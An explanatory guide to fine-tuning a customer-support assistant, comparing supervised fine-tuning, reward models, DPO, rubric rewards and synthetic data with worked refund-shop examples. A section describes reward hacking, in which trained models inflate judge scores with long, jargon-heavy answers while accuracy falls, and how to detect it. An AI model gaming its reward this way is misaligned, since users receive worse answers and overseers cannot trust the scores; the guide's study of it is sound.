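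*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support assistant for T-Tech's referral programme that met most of these conditions. When the assistant used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, a judge flagged 68.6% of its written answers for making unsupported claims, contradicting the records or breaking a rule. An automatic search for a better prompt lowered this to 58.6%, and fine-tuning lowered it to 8.6%.

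However, GPT-5.5 reached 17.5% with only a prompt. In a live trial it closed 85.2% of conversations without a human, slightly more than the fine-tuned model's 84.4%. T-Tech preferred its own model because it wanted to control costs and avoid depending on an outside provider. A team without those concerns should try a stronger model before fine-tuning.

### What each method trains on

Take the customer with the cracked blender, whom the assistant offered a refund but asked to pay the return postage. The support lead corrected the reply so that it promised a prepaid label. The shop could use this conversation in four ways:

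| Method | Training data | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The conversation and the corrected reply | Makes the corrected reply more likely |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | The conversation and both replies, with the corrected one marked as better | Teaches a second model to score replies, then favours replies with high scores |
| Direct preference optimisation | The same preference pair | Makes the corrected reply more likely relative to the original |
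| Rubric rewards | The conversation and a list of criteria, such as "says that the shop pays the postage" | Favours replies that meet more of the criteria, according to a judge |

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains a model to imitate demonstrations. For a conversation *x* and a corrected reply *y*, it minimises

loss = −log π(*y* | *x*),

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model would write exactly that reply. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so training makes each token of the support lead's reply a little more likely, given everything before it.

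The model imitates everything in a demonstration, including facts it can't access. Human support staff can often see records that the assistant can't. When Stoianov and colleagues checked 2,760 old staff replies against the assistant's own sources, they could fully verify only about three-quarters of the factual claims. If the support lead writes "I can see the courier reported damage" and the assistant has no access to courier reports, training on that reply teaches the assistant to make up such claims.

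Stoianov and colleagues had a model rewrite the staff's replies using only claims it could support. An assistant trained on the rewritten replies addressed what the customer needed in 55.2% of cases, compared with 80.4% for one trained on selected traces from GPT-5.5. One likely reason is that a finished reply doesn't show which records to look up. The refund shop's demonstrations should therefore include the tool calls as well as the replies.

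**A reward model** stands in for human raters, who couldn't possibly grade every reply a model writes during training. It is usually a language model that gives each reply a score, *r*. Developers fit it to preference pairs by minimising

loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*)),

where *a* is the better reply, *b* is the worse one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the corrected blender reply scores 2 and the original scores 1, the reward model predicts that a person would prefer the correction with probability σ(1), or 73%.

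Reinforcement learning then has the assistant write new replies and adjusts its weights to increase

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)),

where π₀ is the model before this stage of training. The second term is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It takes points away as the assistant's replies become less like those of the starting model, and β sets how many.

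OpenAI's InstructGPT made fine-tuning on human feedback well known. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training. But *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls the method "fiddly".

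**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** needs no reward model. It trains the assistant directly on preference pairs by minimising

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(*a* | *x*) / π₀(*a* | *x*)) − log(π(*b* | *x*) / π₀(*b* | *x*))]).

The first logarithm in the square brackets shows how much more likely the better reply has become since training started, and the second shows the same for the worse reply. The difference between them is the progress on this pair. This difference is multiplied by β. With a lower β, the model must change more before the loss becomes small, so it can move further from where it started. The function σ turns the result into a probability, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is low.

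At the start, the model is unchanged, so the difference is 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the corrected blender reply and halves that of the original. The difference becomes log 4, or 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63, so training still pushes strongly in the same direction. The loss depends only on the difference, so it can also fall while both replies become less likely. Developers therefore need to read what the model writes, even when the loss has fallen.

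**Rubric rewards** replace the reward model with a judge and a list of criteria. A common procedure is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the assistant writes several replies to the same conversation and training favours those that score above the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the blender rubric gives half a point for offering a refund and half for saying that the shop pays the postage. One of four replies does both, two offer only the refund, and one refuses a refund. Their rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so their advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the complete reply more likely and the refusal less likely. If all four replies offer the refund but omit the postage, they get the same score and the assistant learns nothing from them. This method therefore works best on conversations that the assistant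 sometimes gets right.

### How much human data each method has needed

Early projects used very different amounts of human feedback. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and on ranked answers to about 33,000. A year later, the LIMA project trained a 65-billion-parameter model to follow general instructions with 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations. LIMA argues that a model learns nearly all its knowledge before fine-tuning, which mainly teaches it a style of answering. If so, a small set of demonstrations may work less well when the model has to learn new facts, such as a shop's refund policy.

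Recent projects often use a few thousand training examples. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) used 5,125 demonstrations and 1,018 preference pairs to train a small model to handle customer complaints. Models wrote the demonstrations, but people screened them and selected the preference pairs.

Fine-tuning with expert rubrics has worked with about 1,000 tasks. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on roughly 900 prompts, such as scheduling problems and business documents. The share of criteria it met on unseen prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, almost matching a model about 60 times its size that had not been fine-tuned this way. It also improved on two outside tests. These figures come from a single training run, and the researchers work for Surge AI, which sells expert data.

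Preparing 900 prompts also takes more work than it might seem. The experts wrote a median of 19 criteria per prompt, or about 17,000 in total. They tested each criterion by grading a response by hand, editing it so that the verdict should change, and checking that the judge's verdict did change. Even at two minutes per criterion, this would take 570 hours, or nearly five years of the support lead's available time.

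Surge AI's other experiment is closer to the refund shop's work. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulates a computer-parts retailer with customer records, policies and 23 tools. Some tasks involve deciding whether a customer qualifies for a refund. After training on 1,000 tasks with expert rubrics, a large open model met every criterion on 36.8% of unseen tasks, up from 25.4%, though it still failed almost two-thirds of them. Its score on a separate customer-service test rose from 68.7% to 76.1%.

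A shop with one expert can reuse the same criteria across many conversations. T-Tech's assessors reviewed 674 of its assistant's answers, and the team turned the recurring errors into 14 yes-or-no checks, such as whether the assistant had ignored a customer's frustration. It kept the ten checks for errors that were frequent and much more common in the assistant's replies than in the staff's. The team then replaced a general score for following the rules with these checks and a penalty for missing what the customer needed. The share of answers the judge flagged fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, and the share of cases in which the assistant addressed the customer's need rose by ten percentage points. At three minutes each, reviewing 674 answers would take the support lead about 34 hours. The training used 4,270 old conversations, which a company with a support desk already has.

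### Demonstrations or preferences

A team with a fixed budget has to decide how to split it between demonstrations and preference pairs. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) reports more than 1,000 training runs on summaries, general helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. With fewer than 1,000 examples, spending everything on demonstrations worked best. As the budget grew, it usually helped to spend a larger share on preference pairs. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with three-quarters demonstrations.

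Training without demonstrations worked badly, particularly in mathematics. The base model often gave an answer without any working, so it had to learn the step-by-step format before preferences between worked solutions could help much. Using even 10% of the budget for demonstrations largely solved this. But Raghavendra and colleagues started from base models, which haven't yet learned to act as assistants. The refund shop would probably start from a model already trained as an assistant, so it may need fewer demonstrations to teach the format.

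The exact split matters less than these results might suggest. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, found that on most tasks, a range covering 55% to 75% of the possible splits came within 10% of the best result. They suggest trying five splits on a small model, finding the range that comes within 5% to 10% of the best, and using the middle of that range for the larger model. In their tests, this gave a result within the chosen margin at least 94% of the time. They based this on budgets of at least 5,000 examples because results from smaller budgets were too noisy.

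If each demonstration takes three to six and a half minutes, the support lead could write about 90 to 200 a month, so collecting 1,000 would take five to 11 months. Until then, it makes sense to use them all for SFT. The original replies are also worth keeping for preference pairs. If the shop later adds DPO, it should use different conversations for SFT and DPO where it can, because Raghavendra and colleagues got worse results in early experiments when they reused prompts.

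### When the reward rises and the answers get worse

A reward model or a judge only approximates what people want. At first, the replies it scores highly tend to be better, but training reinforces any reply with a high score, including one whose high score is a mistake. Suppose the refund judge tends to pass long, courteous refusals. The assistant may rarely write them today, but each one that scores well during training makes another more likely. The judge caught 79% of failures before training, and it could catch far fewer afterwards, because the assistant would be making more of the mistakes that the judge misses.

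This is called reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied it in 2023 by training models against an imperfect reward model and checking the results with a better one. The imperfect model's score can keep rising after the better model's score has started to fall, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. DPO has no separate reward model, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline when DPO moves a model too far from its starting point.

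A model trained with rubrics can also score higher while its answers get worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small model on medical questions with rubric rewards. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, the kind it had trained on. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on HealthBench's separate consensus criteria, which were written by physicians and never used in training. Its answers had become four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model produced almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One of them was not to bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

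*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar failure in a legal model. During training, the model's reward rose and its answers grew longer, with more citations and legal jargon. But its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got only four right that it had previously answered incorrectly.

In the medical study, a model applied the physicians' criteria, so the result doesn't directly show what physicians would think of the answers. T-Tech's results come from customers and human assessors. T-Tech trained one version of its assistant partly by rewarding replies that resembled templates of good staff replies. A judge calibrated against human labels preferred this version to the final one in 74.2% of the comparisons that produced a winner. With real customers, however, the template-trained version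 closed 78.6% of conversations without a human, compared with 84.4% for the final version. Assessors found critical errors in 2.8% of its conversations, compared with 0.9% for the final version.

### Keeping the reward honest

A larger KL penalty keeps the assistant closer to the starting model, which gives it less opportunity to exploit the judge but also limits what it can learn. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on the physicians' criteria recovered only when the penalty was so high that the assistant stopped learning. Shortening the answers by 42% didn't help either, so their length was more a symptom of the problem than its cause.

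A more accurate judge helps considerably. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak judge with a strong one. For criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met, they measured the share of verdicts that three stronger models all rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

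Even the strong judge couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubrics. When they judged overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues found that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for checking that statements were true or that something was absent. The refund shop's rubric should therefore also penalise errors, such as promising a refund the policy doesn't allow.

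How a rubric adds up its points also matters. Suppose the blender rubric has five criteria of equal weight: thank the customer, name the product, say how long the refund will take, offer the refund, and pay the postage. A reply that does everything except pay the postage still scores 80%. If the last two criteria count only when the reply meets both, it scores 60%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a version of this idea that also cancels a group's points after a serious error, such as delaying urgent care. This version raised the trained model's score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, a large improvement but still well below the 54.1 the model had scored before any training. Plain SFT on demonstrations from the same collection of medical data produced a higher score than the untrained model's, which is a good reason to try SFT first.

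Developers can also stop training before the model gets worse. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), researchers graded a model's answers to unfamiliar questions every 20 training steps, using both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. A growing gap between the two scores is a warning sign. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model trained with the weak judge scored highest on HealthBench at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement, but the weak judge's scores showed no sign of the decline.

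A second judge may miss the same faults as the first, so people need to read some of the new replies. At several points in training, the support lead could label 50 of them at random, which would take 75 minutes each time. The margin of error would be about nine percentage points, so this would catch a collapse but not a slow decline. The shop could also use the new labels to retrain the reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

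### Too little data and forgotten skills

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can leave a model worse than before. Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on people's preferences between summaries, using SFT followed by DPO. They then had a judge compare its summaries with reference summaries:

| Human-labelled examples | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41% |
| 230 | 20% |
| 769 | 28% |
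| 3,000 | 31% |
| 6,000 | 42% |
| 12,000 | 53% |

The model needed about 6,000 examples, costing an estimated $7,800, to recover its original performance. Two other models didn't get worse, but they could barely summarise to begin with, so they had little skill to lose. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset can disrupt an existing skill before there is enough data to improve it. This is compatible with the advice to use SFT for fewer than 1,000 examples, which concerns the best way to train on a small dataset, though sometimes it is better not to train at all.

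Training can also damage skills that the dataset doesn't cover, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT improved the target skills but lowered scores on general skills, such as following instructions and understanding other languages, by an average of 33.2 percentage points. Even closely related skills can suffer. The medical SFT model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gained nine points on HealthBench but lost almost six on medical exam questions. A refund assistant trained on 1,000 English conversations might get better at recognising faults but start replying to Spanish-speaking customers in English or ignoring the instruction to hand angry customers over to a human.

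There are several ways to reduce forgetting:

- **Replay** mixes some of the model's original training data, or ordinary answers from the untrained model, into the new dataset. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) calls this simple and effective.
- **A KL penalty** can be added to SFT as well. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found settings that greatly reduced forgetting while the model still learned the new task.
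- **Reinforcement learning** tends to cause less forgetting than SFT for the same improvement on the new task, according to *RL's Razor* (2025). The further a model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, the more it had forgotten.

Lowering the learning rate, which makes each change to the weights smaller, is a less reliable way to limit forgetting. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (2025), a lower rate left a model worse at the new task and still caused substantial forgetting.

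### A test set that training never touched

As with prompts and judges, the final test needs conversations that were not used for training, choosing settings or deciding when to stop. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model with rubric rewards, scored ten versions on 81 prompts and picked the best. It measured the improvement on the same 81 prompts, where the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. Some of that small gain may be luck, because the version was chosen for its high score on those prompts.

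The shop should set its test conversations aside before training. Krishnan and colleagues did this by computing a code from the contents of each preference pair and using it to assign the pair to the training or test set. Identical pairs therefore always ended up in the same set, even after they reshuffled the data. Near-duplicates need more care. If 30 customers complain about the same batch of cracked blenders, all 30 conversations should go in the same set.

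The support lead needs to judge the fine-tuned assistant's new replies without knowing which version wrote them. The developers should compare the fine-tuned assistant with their best prompt, and also test skills that training wasn't meant to change. With 200 labelled conversations for each version, a fall in the failure rate from 12% to 6% would be only just large enough to distinguish from chance.

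If the new version passes, a trial with a random share of customers can show whether it helps them. T-Tech's final trial compared its fine-tuned assistant with its old scripted chatbot, in about 17,500 conversations each. The assistant closed 80.8% of its conversations without a human, compared with 63.3% for the chatbot. Conversations also close when customers give up, so T-Tech checked how many customers came back within 48 hours. The share was 28.9% with the assistant and 34.1% with the chatbot, which suggests that the assistant solved more problems.

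## What synthetic data can and cannot replace

The refund shop's support lead has ten hours a month, while a language model can write thousands of conversations overnight. A model can invent customer messages (synthetic inputs), write replies for the assistant to learn from (synthetic outputs) or mark replies as pass or fail, as the judge does (synthetic labels). These jobs require different knowledge: an invented message only has to resemble something a customer might write, but a label has to match the support lead's verdict.

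### Inventing test messages

Before launch, the shop has no conversations to read. hamel.dev recommends synthetic inputs for this stage, and later for testing known failures that seldom appear in real traffic. A model that is simply asked for test questions tends to produce generic, repetitive ones. Developers get better results if they first list the ways in which requests differ, called dimensions, and combine their values. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* often combines a product feature, a situation and a type of user. The refund shop might use these:

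| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Complaint | Stopped working, arrived damaged, doesn't fit another product, no longer wanted |
| Age of the order | 10 days, 40 days, 11 months, 14 months |
| Information given | Complete, no order number, wrong product name |
| Mood | Calm, angry |

There are 96 combinations. The developers write about 20 by hand, which makes them think about what could go wrong, and a model proposes more. The model then turns each combination into a message in a separate prompt, which avoids repetitive phrasing. "Doesn't fit another product, 40 days, no order number, angry" might become "these headphones wont even connect to my phone and your site said they would. i want my money back". Asking a model for plausible combinations produces more realistic ones but misses rare cases, which developers can cover by generating every combination and deleting the impossible ones.

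Only the customer's message should be synthetic. The real assistant must answer it, so that the trace shows what the search step and the tools do. The developers also have to prepare the database, since a message about a 40-day-old order is useless if no such order exists. The support lead then reads the traces as usual.

Such a test can reveal a failure, but it can't show how common the failure is. The overall failure rate is

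failure rate = Σ (share of requests in each group) × (failure rate in that group),

and the developers chose the shares themselves. Suppose the assistant fails on 60% of messages about incompatible products and 5% of all others. A quarter of the synthetic messages concern incompatibility, because it is one of four complaints in the table, so the assistant fails on 19% of the test. If only 2% of real customers have this problem, it fails on 6% of real requests.

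The failure rates within each group may also be wrong if real messages are messier than the synthetic ones. hamel.dev warns against relying on synthetic data for specialised documents, less common languages, high-stakes fields and user groups that models represent poorly, and in any case where nobody can check whether the examples are realistic.

### Simulated customers

A customer who has to answer the assistant's questions is harder to simulate. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 models play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks from an airline and a shop. The same assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

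Models playing customers were easier to deal with than people. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29%. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and complained less when something went wrong. When Zhou and colleagues described these differences in one simulator's prompt, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. Models also rated the conversations too generously afterwards. The people were playing a role too, with no money at stake, so real customers may be even harder to deal with.

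The choice of simulator can affect test results more than the change a team wants to test. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the assistant the same and changed only the model that played the customer, and the assistant's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. With real people in the United States, the assistant succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The simulated results were also further from the real ones for AAVE speakers, so a team that tested only with simulated customers could miss the gap between the two groups.

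Simulation is still a cheap way to compare many versions of an assistant. Zhou and colleagues suggest repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to check whether the versions rank in the same order.

### What a generator doesn't know

Suppose nobody has told a model how the support lead treats slow toasters. It can write 1,000 toaster complaints with verdicts, but all the verdicts will reflect its own guess about the rule. In information theory, this is the data-processing inequality. If *S* is the support lead's standard, *K* is everything the generator has learned or been told, and *D* is the data it produces from *K*, then

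I(*S*; *D*) ≤ I(*S*; *K*),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The generator's data can't reveal more about the standard than the generator knew.

A similar limit applies to statistics. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) cites a result by Awan and Cai on estimates from synthetic data. If somebody fits a statistical model to real data and generates an equal amount of synthetic data from it, an estimate from the synthetic data has twice the variance of one from the real data. For an average based on *n* real items and *m* synthetic ones drawn from the fitted model, the variance is roughly

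σ²/*n* + σ²/*m*.

Unlimited synthetic data would eliminate the second term but not the first. The support lead's 200 labels gave a failure rate of 12%, with a margin of error of 4.5 points. Generating a million conversations with a 12% failure rate would not change that margin.

In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) asked a model to write claims about a text and label each one true or false. About 90% of its claims were true, compared with 33% to 60% in the human-written datasets. The model could write false claims, but it had no information about how many the datasets contained. The researchers fixed this by specifying which label each claim should have.

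The argument still leaves room for useful synthetic data. A large model already contains a good deal of information about broken kettles and polite refusals, and a smaller model can learn it from examples the large model writes. People can write down what the large model lacks. Information can also enter after the model has written something. If code rejects every reply that announces a refund missing from the payment record, the remaining replies contain information from that record, which the model never had access to.

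### Feedback from written principles

The best-known method of this kind uses a constitution, a written list of principles for a model's behaviour. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model use such principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests, then trained it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model used the principles to choose the less harmful of two answers. These choices replaced human preference labels for harmlessness, but people still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

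This fits the argument about missing facts, because people wrote the principles. One sentence can guide thousands of labels if it determines the right label in each case and the model applies it as the author intended. "The shop pays the return postage on faulty goods" probably meets both conditions. "Hand over customers who are too angry" doesn't, because only the support lead knows how angry is too angry.

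Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, show how much the wording of a rule can matter. In a pilot, they asked people for a single overall verdict on whether German TikTok comments were hostile towards immigrants, and agreement was very poor (kappa 0.175). Agreement became moderate after they split the task into two questions: whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrays immigrants negatively.

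GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 comments for $28, while people answering the same two questions labelled 3,800 for $316. Small classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did better than those trained on the human labels when tested on comments that several people had labelled. This advantage depended on the two questions. When GPT-5.2 answered them, it marked 22% of the comments as hostile, about the same rate as in the human-labelled test comments. When it gave a single overall verdict instead, it marked 30% as hostile.

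*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) cites an older, less favourable result, a 2023 study by Mohta and colleagues in which models trained on LLM labels consistently did worse than those trained on human labels. Models have improved since then, but Hakimi and colleagues also had far more labels from GPT-5.2 than from people, and people had already done the difficult part by working out which questions to ask. Without the human-labelled test comments, the researchers couldn't have known that the single question worked badly.

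### Replacing human examples one for one

Ashok and May measured how much of a human-written training set synthetic data could replace. They used eight datasets, four on whether a text supports a claim and four on answering questions about a text. They gave GPT-3.5 the same texts, along with three human-written examples each time, and had it generate new claims or questions with their answers. They then fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on training sets of a fixed size with a growing share of synthetic items, and tested it on human-written ones.

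On almost all the datasets, performance fell only slightly until 90% of the training items were synthetic, then dropped sharply. In a closer test, where most training sets had 5,000 items, including 125 human-written items gave reliably better results than using only synthetic ones. The pattern also appeared when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the synthetic items, but the models tested are all old now, and a current one might need less human help.

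The few human items may have taught the model what the test items looked like. GPT-3.5's questions were longer than people's and copied more of the text's wording. On a dataset outside the training mixture, performance declined steadily as the synthetic share grew, and a small number of human items no longer had an outsized effect. The refund shop should therefore take its human-labelled examples from its own customers.

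The set-up also favoured synthetic data. People had written the underlying texts, and GPT-3.5's prompt for each item included a fresh selection of human examples. A team that asks a model to invent whole conversations from a short description would give it much less help.

### Spending the same money

Human examples were more valuable than synthetic ones in that study, but they also cost more. Banerjee and colleagues compared the two at equal cost. For the synthetic data, a small model wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ended each with two alternative answers. A larger model chose the better answer by a majority of 32 votes. For general helpfulness, each synthetic preference pair cost about one cent, nearly all of it for the judging. A human-labelled pair cost an estimated $1.30, about 127 times as much.

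Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained on each kind of data, and another model judged how often their answers beat reference answers.

| | Synthetic data | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | Matched or beat human data in every comparison, with most of the gain in the first few hundred dollars | Little improvement, and sometimes a decline |
| $13,000, helpfulness | Not tested; results had already levelled off | Beat the best synthetic result for two of three models |
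| $13,000, summaries | Not tested; results had already levelled off | Never reached the best synthetic result |

More synthetic data could also make a model worse. Olmo-3-7B's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 level, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that data quality limited the results, since all the examples came from one small generator and one judge. A stronger generator might have produced better results.

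One human dataset did much worse than the others. Its preferences were inferred from the scores of Reddit comments, which also depend on how funny and visible a comment is. Models trained on it performed worse than they had before the training.

Mixing human and synthetic data almost always did worse than using the better source alone. The researchers spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. These mixtures were very different from Ashok and May's, so the two results may not conflict. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that 5% of the budget bought about 64,000 of them, while the other 95% bought 9,500 human pairs. The study didn't test adding 125 carefully chosen human examples to a synthetic set, which Banerjee and colleagues suggest as future work.

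The results also depend heavily on model judges. One model labelled the synthetic data and another graded the trained models, so a shared bias could favour synthetic data. To check the grader, two of the researchers judged 50 comparisons per task themselves. The grader agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time on helpfulness, and 78% and 66% on summaries. The two researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on summaries. The grader was therefore about as reliable as another person, but 50 comparisons are too few to rule out a moderate bias towards one kind of training data.

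The summary results need particular caution because the judge was instructed to favour short, well-formatted summaries, even if they covered somewhat less. Models trained on synthetic data wrote an average of 92 tokens, compared with 213 for those trained on human data. Also, a model that perfectly imitated the human-approved reference summaries would win only about half of its comparisons with them. Llama-3.1-8B won 59% after training on human data and 72% after training on synthetic data. A fairer test would have people choose directly between these two models' summaries.

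### How many synthetic examples equal one human example

The two studies are easier to reconcile by comparing what a human example is worth with what it costs. Ashok and May fitted a curve to the results of training on synthetic data alone,

performance = *a*₀ + *a*₁ ln(number of synthetic items),

then added 200 human items and calculated how many extra synthetic ones would have produced the same gain. Because the curve is logarithmic, small gains translate into large numbers. Suppose doubling a set of 2,000 synthetic items adds one point, and 200 human items add three. Matching them would take three doublings, or 14,000 more synthetic items, which is 70 for each human one.

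These are the medians for the four datasets they analysed this way:

| Dataset | Extra synthetic items needed to match 200 human ones | Per human item | Cheaper source if human items cost 127 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairyTaleQA | 36,901 | 185 | Human |
| WANLI | 16,905 | 85 | Synthetic |
| ROPES | 6,006 | 30 | Synthetic |
| FEVER | 237 | 1.2 | Synthetic |

A human item can therefore improve a model as much as 85 synthetic ones and still be the more expensive way to get that improvement. On FEVER, adding either kind of data had stopped improving performance, so the low figure is weak evidence about human data in general.

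The paper appears to have its price comparison for WANLI backwards. It states that human annotation becomes more cost-effective if a synthetic item costs more than 73 times as much as a human one, but the calculation implies that human annotation is more cost-effective when a human item costs less than about 73 times as much as a synthetic one.

This comparison is only illustrative. The price ratio comes from preference pairs, while the values come from claims and questions, and the two studies measured performance differently. For summaries, the price ratio was about 67 rather than 127, which would make human data the cheaper choice on WANLI. The estimates also vary widely. For FairyTaleQA, the middle half range from about 76 to more than 4,000 synthetic items per human item. They also apply only to the first 200 human items, and later ones would probably add less.

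The refund shop's prices are similar. At $30 an hour, a demonstration that takes the support lead four minutes costs $2. Its value depends on whether it contains information the generator lacks. A demonstration of an ordinary polite refund adds little, but the first one involving a slow toaster adds a rule. Once the support lead has written that rule down, a model can produce as many toaster examples as the shop needs, so another toaster demonstration from the lead is worth much less.

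### Model collapse

Synthetic data can also cause model collapse when each version of a model learns from the previous version's output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as a decline in performance as successive models train on more and more synthetic data. Repeated fine-tuning can also cause it.

Rare cases are especially likely to be lost. Suppose 1% of the refund shop's customers complain about incompatible products. If a model generates 100 conversations at the same rate, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the problem. If none does, a new model trained only on those conversations won't learn about the complaint, and neither will any later model trained on its output. If the shop keeps the original conversations in the training set, every later model will still be trained on examples of the complaint.

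In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained a series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous training data, the models got steadily worse. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the models stayed as good or improved slightly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows the benefit of keeping a good starting set, even one written by models.

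Simple linear models help to explain the result. If new data replace the old, each generation adds the same amount of error, so after *n* generations the error is *n* times as large as after the first. If data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/*n* of the total, and its contribution to the error shrinks to about 1/*n*². The total error is then at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error of the first generation. Keeping old data is not a complete cure, though. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

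*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches the gloomier conclusion that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Yet *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that when data accumulate, the error stays within a limit even though the share of real data falls towards zero. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixture with the same amount of purely real data and counts any lasting loss as collapse, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error keeps growing.

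The refund shop runs little risk by training once on examples written by a stronger model, but training every new version on the last version's unreviewed replies is dangerous. The shop should keep the support lead's corrections and a sample of real conversations in every training set, and test new versions on real complaints, including rare ones.

### Sending items to people or models

When a model can label most items well, people can concentrate on the rest. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites a 2021 study that cut labelling costs by 50% to 96% by having people relabel only the items a model was least confident about.

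*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) looks for a model's likely mistakes in another way. GPT-4o labels all the preference pairs, following written principles and a few examples. A reward model trained on those labels learns the most common patterns, so when a label conflicts with its scores, the label is probably wrong or the pair is difficult to judge. People check a selection of those pairs, and the process repeats with the corrected labels.

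On a set of chatbot answers, GPT-4o's labels alone gave 74.7% accuracy. Repeating the training without human labels did not meaningfully improve accuracy. Adding human labels to a selected 6% of the pairs raised it to 89.6%, a much larger gain than from labelling the same number of random pairs. A language model trained on the resulting data did slightly better than one trained on human labels alone, according to a model judge.

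That accuracy suggests unusually consistent labels. Banerjee and colleagues cite 63% agreement between people on helpfulness comparisons from the same collection. At that level, even a perfect predictor could match one person's choices only about 76% of the time. With ordinary, noisier labels, the gain from checking 6% of the pairs could be much smaller. Hakimi and colleagues found that choosing informative comments for labelling was not reliably better than choosing them at random, although they were training a classifier from scratch instead of correcting a model's labels.

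Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, add a limit on the error rate. Their method gives easy items to a fast model, harder ones to a slower reasoning model and the hardest to a person. People label a random sample of items, which the method uses to set the two cutoffs between these groups. It chooses the cheapest cutoffs for which

estimated error + *z* × *s*/√*m* ≤ ε,

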